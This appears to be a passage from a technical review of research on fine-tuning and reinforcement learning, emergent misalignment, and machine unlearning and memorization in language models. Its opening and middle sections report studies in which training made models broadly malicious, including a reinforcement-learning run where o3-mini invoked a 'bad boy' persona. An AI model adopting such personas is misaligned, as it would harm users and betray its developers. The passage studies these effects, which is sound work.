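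These results are evidence against the idea that a single evil speaker takes over in every context, but they fit the idea of several speakers, each more likely in contexts that resemble the training data. Wang and colleagues had already found that obviously wrong advice activated features for sarcasm, while subtly wrong advice activated one for understatement. The idea of several speakers is harder to test, though, because a researcher can propose a new speaker to fit almost any result.

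Li and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to act evil. The second group showed no consistent link between distance and malice. The correlation averaged close to zero but ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models, so the contrast with fine-tuning is less clear than the averages suggest.

Blocking the relevant features doesn't permanently prevent misalignment either. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), it worked for one epoch, but misalignment returned with longer training. The features may therefore be only the easiest of several ways for the model to produce the same behaviour.

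Researchers also disagree about how easily misalignment can be undone. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which cut misaligned answers to 0.1%. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, cutting them to 0.5%. These results fit the idea that the model had switched to a different speaker better than the idea that it had stored thousands of separate habits. However, *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similar quick recovery in its own experiments came largely from a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could again be pushed back and forth between good and bad behaviour.

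### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Chu and colleagues compared the two methods in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), using a card game and a navigation task. Models trained by reinforcement learning generalized to changed rules, while models trained by supervised fine-tuning did not. The reinforcement learning still needed some supervised fine-tuning first, to make the model's answers follow a stable format.

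In the card game, the model must combine four cards to make 24. During training, jacks, queens and kings always count as 10, so two jacks, a four and an ace give 10 + 10 + 4 × 1. If the prompt says that a jack now counts as 5, the right answer is 5 × 4 + 5 − 1. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) reproduced the failure in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, where accuracy under new rules like this rose briefly and then usually fell to near zero.

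To find out why models did badly when the rules of a card game changed, Lin and colleagues gave them the new instructions but scored the answers by the old rules. In most cases, the models then did almost as well as on ordinary training problems. They could still play the game but ignored the sentence stating the rule, which, unlike the problems, had never varied in training. When the researchers varied the card values during training, the models learned to read the rule and did much better with values they had not seen. The same remedy worked in a puzzle about pushing boxes, where random words replaced "up", "down", "left" and "right".

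Training on worked solutions helped models with harder problems, such as hands of five cards, but varying the instructions did not. Combining the two matched or beat reinforcement learning in both games.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found a similar problem in comparisons of reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning on mathematics. Reinforcement learning usually trains on several attempts at each question, eight in this study, while supervised fine-tuning often uses one solution. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematical problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of reasoning task. With one correct solution per problem, the supervised model did about as well as the reinforcement learning model in mathematics but worse on the other tasks. With about 138,000 solutions, as many as reinforcement learning had used, it did as well on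 both mathematics and the other tasks. About 98,000 of those solutions were wrong, so the benefit did not come only from more correct answers.

The larger sets also contained more of the rare problem-solving methods, out of 138 that an AI model identified. Hou and colleagues think this variety explains the improvement. That is plausible, and it resembles the earlier finding that models needed enough different tasks before they generalized, but answer formatting may account for part of the original gap. One supervised model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with up to ten options. Random guessing would do better, so the scoring program probably couldn't read many of the model's answers.

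In both replies, much of the supervised data came from models already trained by reinforcement learning. Lin and colleagues took their worked solutions from one such model, and the best mixture in Hou and colleagues' experiments drew 90% of its data from another. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore pass on general skills, but these results don't show that it could have produced them without reinforcement learning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also treats the data as the problem, and proposes filtering it to narrow the gap between the two methods in models that handle images.

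Reinforcement learning can also make a model broadly misaligned, even when the model receives only a score and has no malicious text to copy. Wang and colleagues saw this happen when they rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers in a single subject. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona.

### Why some behaviour spreads

What a model learns from its training examples, including how far a behaviour spreads, depends partly on what it already associates with them. The clearest evidence is in *Model Spec Midtraining*, where Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about different sets of principles, then gave them identical fine-tuning. The models ended up with different values.

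Varying the context around an example also helps. Kutasov and colleagues took a set of harmful requests used in reinforcement learning and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though the requests stayed the same. Which layers training changes may also matter. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), unsafe behaviour spread further when fine-tuning changed only earlier layers than when it changed only later ones.

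The speaker explanation may account for the difference between blackmail and insecure code, but this is conjecture. Almost any assistant would decline to blackmail someone, so an example of declining reveals little about the assistant's character unless it includes the reasons. Quietly giving a user insecure code is much rarer, so each example of it points strongly to an unusual speaker. Researchers could test this by training the same model on good and bad actions that are equally rare, with and without reasons, and measuring how far each behaviour spreads.

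Researchers also judge success differently in the two lines of work. They treat a rise in malicious answers from zero to 5% as a striking case of spread, but a fall in blackmail from 22% to 15% as a failure to generalize. These standards may explain some of the apparent contrast, since a few bad answers are enough to show that a dangerous behaviour has spread, but a developer has to remove nearly all of it.

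## What remains after text is removed from a model

The surest way to remove a passage from a model is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. That costs too much to do for every request, so developers mostly use cheaper methods that alter the existing model. A retrained model is still the standard for judging those methods, although even it can produce some of the deleted text.

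### Measuring what one document adds

Comparing models trained with and without a document is also the most direct way to measure how much they memorized from it. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, defined the counterfactual memorization of a document x as

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

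Accuracy is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly, given the true tokens before each one. Suppose six models train on different random parts of a collection, and three of those parts include a 20-token notice about a village fair. The three that trained on the notice predict 17, 18 and 19 of its tokens, an average of 90%. The other three predict 8, 9 and 10, or 45%, from their general knowledge of English. The notice's counterfactual memorization is the difference, 0.90 − 0.45 = 0.45. For a line from a common software licence, the two averages might be 99% and 98%, for a score of 0.01.

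Random differences between training runs can hide the effect of one document, so a single pair of models would not be enough. Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. This let them use the same 400 models to score every document. In a collection of news articles, a notice in capital letters scored 0.65, a report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28, and a templated article about stock options scored 0.04.

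The models may have stored the template's wording despite its low score. If a page has ten copies, a random quarter of the collection that leaves out one of them still includes at least one of the other nine 92% of the time. Among the roughly 38,000 articles with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (correlation −0.39), whereas extraction rates rise with the number of copies. Counterfactual memorization is an estimate of what deleting one document would change. Deleting one copy of a widely copied text would change almost nothing, so a developer would have to find and delete every copy.

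### Retraining without the completed passages

In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tried to delete all the copies. They trained models with 304 million to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and recorded the cases where it produced exactly the next 25. The smallest model completed 76,648 of these sequences and the largest 175,813. They deleted the completed sequences from the data and trained new models from scratch.

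When only exact 50-token matches were deleted from the training data, new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. This share stayed fairly stable across model sizes. A much stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a target sequence, cut the share to about 1%. But it also deleted 31% of the training data, compared with 0.05% for the exact filter.

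Many of the sequences that survived the exact filter came from page templates. One genealogy site uses the same questions for every surname, so a model can complete the page on the McSweeney family after training on the pages for other families. Other surviving sequences included citation formats and a standard definition of dyslexia. The researchers searched the original data for a few randomly chosen survivors and found near-copies of each. With stricter filters, more of the survivors were simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. A model that continues such a count is generalizing, but one that completes the definition of dyslexia has memorized it from copies the filter missed.

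The 40% figure is partly due to the short test, which required 25 tokens instead of the usual 50. But Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) replicated the effect in *Train Once, Answer All* while training a 1.5-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 on 210 billion tokens. The model completed 74.4% of the test sequences, although none of them occurred word for word in its training data (an appendix gives the figure only as "above 60%"). The rate may be higher because the larger training set probably contained more near-copies.

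### Completing a text that no filter would find

Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose three texts of about 250 tokens each that were newer than the models' training data, including part of a newspaper article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. They fine-tuned models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters on altered versions of each text that shared no long run of tokens with the original. In many cases, a model could complete the original text after a few updates, sometimes word for word.

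Models mostly failed to learn the full text from short fragments padded with random tokens, even though the fragments together contained all of it. Versions of the full text with random tokens in many places worked much better, and even the smallest model succeeded when about half of the tokens were random. Tokens missing from one version were present in others, so the model could combine the versions. This agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that a noisy copy of a whole passage adds more to memorization than scattered pieces do.

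These results mainly weaken claims that a developer used a particular document, such as a newspaper's own web page instead of quotations from it elsewhere. If a model completes a long, unpredictable passage, its training data almost certainly contained most of the wording in some form. Liu and colleagues found that every survivor had a near-copy or followed a simple pattern. But the completion doesn't show which document the wording came from, so an accuser who needs to prove the source needs other evidence. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, whether the model contained the lyrics did not depend on which web page they came from.

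A model may have learned from a text even if a search finds no 50-token match in its training data, so a dishonest developer could train on disguised test questions and still pass this check. Even a developer who deletes a document and retrains the model can't promise that it will never produce the document's text. Preventing that also requires checking the model's output.

### How approximate unlearning works

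Methods that alter a finished model usually need a forget set, which contains the data to remove, and a retain set, which contains data on which the model should perform as before. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the forget set. Because the loss has no upper limit, too much gradient ascent ruins the model. Gradient difference adds ordinary training on the retain set to limit the damage.

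Negative preference optimization (NPO) weakens its updates as the unwanted answer becomes less likely. In a simple version, it multiplies each update by 2r/(1 + r), where r is the answer's current probability divided by its original probability. The multiplier starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the answer is a hundredth as likely as before.

Other methods train the model to produce a substitute output, such as "I don't know" or equal probabilities for every token. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) instead pushes the model's internal activity in a random direction when it processes the forget set, while keeping its activity on other text close to the original.

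After removing text from a model, researchers have to test both whether the model has forgotten the text and whether the removal damaged its other abilities. Neither test is enough on its own, because a model that writes only gibberish would pass the first and an unaltered model would pass the second.

Early attempts to remove text from models lacked a good baseline for comparison. As *Unlearning What Matters* (2026) recounts, Eldan and Russinovich tried in 2023 to remove the Harry Potter books from a model, and later analyses found traces of them. It would be hard to find a comparable model that had never encountered Harry Potter. In 2024, Maini and colleagues avoided this problem with TOFU, a benchmark with 20 question-and-answer pairs on each of 200 fictitious authors. A model can't have learned the answers in pretraining because the authors don't exist. Researchers fine-tune a model on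 all 4,000 pairs, try to remove 1%, 5% or 10% of them, and compare the result with a model fine-tuned only on the rest.

A method passes TOFU's forgetting test if a statistical comparison of the two models gives a p-value above 0.1. This standard is lenient because failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none. Even so, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that only one of the methods it compared, UNLEARN, passed while keeping the model nearly as useful as before, and that it did so on all three model families tested.

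### Removing biographies from Hubble

In TOFU, the model learns the unwanted facts during fine-tuning, shortly before researchers try to remove them. Hubble allows a harder test because its models learned the inserted texts during pretraining. Wei and colleagues tried to make the larger model trained on 500 billion tokens forget half of the biographies that appeared 256 times in its training data and keep the other half. They did the same with passages from little-read books. An ideal method would make the model perform like the standard model on the removed half and leave everything else unchanged.

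They tried RMU and two other methods, representation rerouting and SatImp, each with many settings, and none reached this target. SatImp, which gives some tokens more weight than others when raising the loss, came closest. All three also worsened performance on the half the model was supposed to keep and on texts it had never seen. The general pattern was the same when they used the biographies or passages to be kept as the retain set.

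The methods damaged the model's performance on unseen texts, which it can't have memorized, so they probably weakened some general knowledge, such as the biographies' shared template, along with the details of particular people.

### Newer benchmarks and methods

In most tests, the questions name the forgotten subject. *ShadowBench* (2026) also tests associations without using the name. The table shows accuracy on these indirect questions and on control questions, with the original model's accuracy set at 100. The last column gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Perplexity was about 5 for both original models.

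| Model and method | Indirect questions | Control questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, gradient ascent | 58 | 77 | 13 |
| Qwen3-8B, gradient difference | 69 | 74 | 12 |
| Qwen3-8B, NPO | 65 | 76 | 34 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient ascent | 39 | 48 | 58 |
| Llama 3 8B, gradient difference | 40 | 52 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B, NPO | 35 | 37 | 82 |

In every row, the drop in accuracy on the control questions was more than half the drop on the indirect questions. Much of the apparent forgetting was therefore general damage to the model, and for Llama 3 with NPO, nearly all of it was.

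Newer methods do better on the usual benchmarks. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) found that training toward equal probabilities clearly beat gradient ascent and NPO on TOFU. Among methods that train the model to give a substitute answer, the best baseline taught it to say "I don't know" while preserving its other answers. With the paper's own addition, that baseline averaged 0.79 when removing 1% of the data and 0.75 when removing 10%. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports gains on all six criteria of MUSE, a benchmark based on news and books: verbatim recall, knowledge of the content, privacy leakage, general usefulness, handling of larger requests, and handling of repeated requests.

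No single removal method is best, since results depend on the test. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) compares its method with seven others that alter the model, including NPO, RMU and SatImp, while other papers use different comparisons. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that privacy rankings change with the data, the model and the attack. It also notes that scores are misleading when the model had never learned the target information, because the method gets credit even though there was nothing to remove.

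### Whether the text is gone or hidden

Text that a model seems to have forgotten often returns after later fine-tuning on harmless data that doesn't contain it. *BLUR* (2025) found that this happened more often when the new data overlapped more with the removed data. Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, argue that similar sentence structure matters more than a shared subject. When they gave each dataset the same amount of training, most of the apparent effect of a shared subject disappeared. Rewording the text to be removed in many different ways before unlearning made it less likely to return and reduced the damage to the model.

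A retrained model is also the right baseline for checking whether later fine-tuning simply taught the model the text again. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) reports that most unlearned image models regained the forgotten material after fine-tuning on the retained data, while a retrained model did not. The fine-tuning data alone can't explain the recovery, so the unlearned models must still have contained some of the information. Fine-tuning on novels likewise restored recall that instruction tuning had hidden in Llama 3.1.

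*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that unlearning can make an answer unlikely while leaving much of what the model learned about it in place, and that new training on related text can then strengthen the answer again. This explanation covers facts learned in fine-tuning, but not in pretraining.

Similar test scores are also weak evidence that two models are similar internally. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) examined 234 unlearned models that handle both images and text. Of those that still performed well on other data, 78% had moved closer to the retrained model's test scores, but 94% had moved farther from it in their internal activity. This internal difference doesn't prove that the data was still there, since models can reach the same behaviour in different ways.

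Tests can also miss a real removal. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models to study what happens when retraining leaves out a single example. Even though the deletion was certain, a membership test often failed to detect it. For 7.8% of the examples, the test succeeded only after the researchers gave it more of the models' internal activity. A developer who has removed someone's data may therefore be unable to prove it.

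### Isolated passages and shared patterns

In principle, a passage that a model stores in isolation should be easier to remove than a style or a widely repeated fact. For example, few other predictions depend on a random identifier from one document, so a model can lose it without much damage. A model learns a philosopher's style from thousands of sentences, so deleting one book would barely change it, and the parameters that produce the style probably also help the model write like other philosophers.

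Luo and colleagues use a simple task to illustrate the difficulty. The training data contains every combination of several colours and shapes once, and a method must remove any chosen combination, such as a red circle, without disturbing the others. The red circle shares its colour with the red triangle and its shape with every other circle. Of the 20 methods they tested, only retraining from scratch worked for every combination.

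The evidence on stored passages is more encouraging. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf et al., 2026) examines passages that Pythia models could recite, half of which occurred at most five times in the training data. Training on other text tended to overwrite the frequently repeated passages, so they had to keep recurring to stay memorized, but it barely affected the rare ones. This suggests that the models stored the rare passages more separately.

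The researchers then identified the parameters that contributed most to memorization and set them to zero. With far less than 0.1% of its parameters zeroed, the one-billion-parameter model stopped reciting almost all of the 64 sampled passages. Its loss on comparable passages it had not memorized rose by less than 0.1.

But this removed recall of all the passages at once, rather than of one chosen passage. In models with up to one billion parameters, disabling a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, had the same effect. The experiment may therefore have disabled a shared mechanism for reciting text and left some of the stored information behind. Eichin and colleagues also caution that the effects on other predictions are unclear.

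How closely a passage resembles ordinary text also affects how well it can be removed. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) trained models on 20,000 short children's stories and 100 passages repeated 128 times each. The repeated passages were ordinary stories in one version and included random tokens in another. The researchers tried to find and remove the neurons (small units inside the network) responsible for the repeated passages. One method removed the random tokens with little damage but worked poorly on the ordinary stories.

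A likely reason is that the model can store an ordinary story in the same weights it uses for grammar and plot. Ghosal and colleagues prove for a simplified network that training favours this sharing. Even a passage from a single source can therefore be hard to remove if it is written in ordinary prose.

How far training has progressed may also matter. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) compared two saved versions of an image classifier, one from before it generalized well and one from after. To forget 15% of the data, the later version needed 5 to 8 steps and the earlier one needed 15 to 20. The advantage nearly disappeared when the models had to forget half of the data.

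### Building models with separate storage

Developers could instead try to keep memorized text separate from the start. Ghosal and colleagues first updated certain neurons only on repeated passages and the rest only on other text. The model learned less well overall, and removing the neurons reserved for repeated passages still damaged it. The two groups had been active together throughout training, so they had come to depend on each other.

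A better method, called memorization sinks, trains a shared group of neurons on every text. Each text also activates its own fixed selection from a second group, the sinks. Patterns common to many texts build up in the shared neurons, where training on other text tends to overwrite the details of any one passage. Those details last longer in the sinks because other texts activate the same sink neurons less often. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

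In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, the removal closed at least half of the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on unseen ones. The models still predicted new stories better than models trained on each story only once, so they kept the benefit of repetition. But up to half of the gap remained, and the researchers did not test whether a determined attacker could still extract the text.

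The method also requires developers to recognize copies of a passage and give them the same label, so that each copy activates the same sinks. It tolerated errors in 10% of these labels but worked much worse with errors in half of them. Near-copies in web data would make accurate labeling difficult, and the method can't help with models already trained.

Storing text in separate modules makes it simpler to delete. *Microfitting* (2026) trains a small adapter for each document and leaves the base model unchanged, so a developer can delete or replace one document's adapter without affecting the others. But separate storage doesn't by itself make recall less likely while the module is in use. In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026), a model with a separate memory module reproduced 49.7% of tested biology passages exactly, compared with 42.4% for a model trained on the same data in the usual way.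 On a test of filling in missing four-word phrases, the figures were 56.5% and 22.6%.

If a developer fine-tunes a model on one author's work with a LoRA adapter and keeps the adapter separate, deleting the adapter restores the original model exactly. This removes the author's style along with any passages the adapter stored, so it doesn't help someone who wants to remove one book but keep the style. It also leaves anything by that author that the base model memorized in pretraining.
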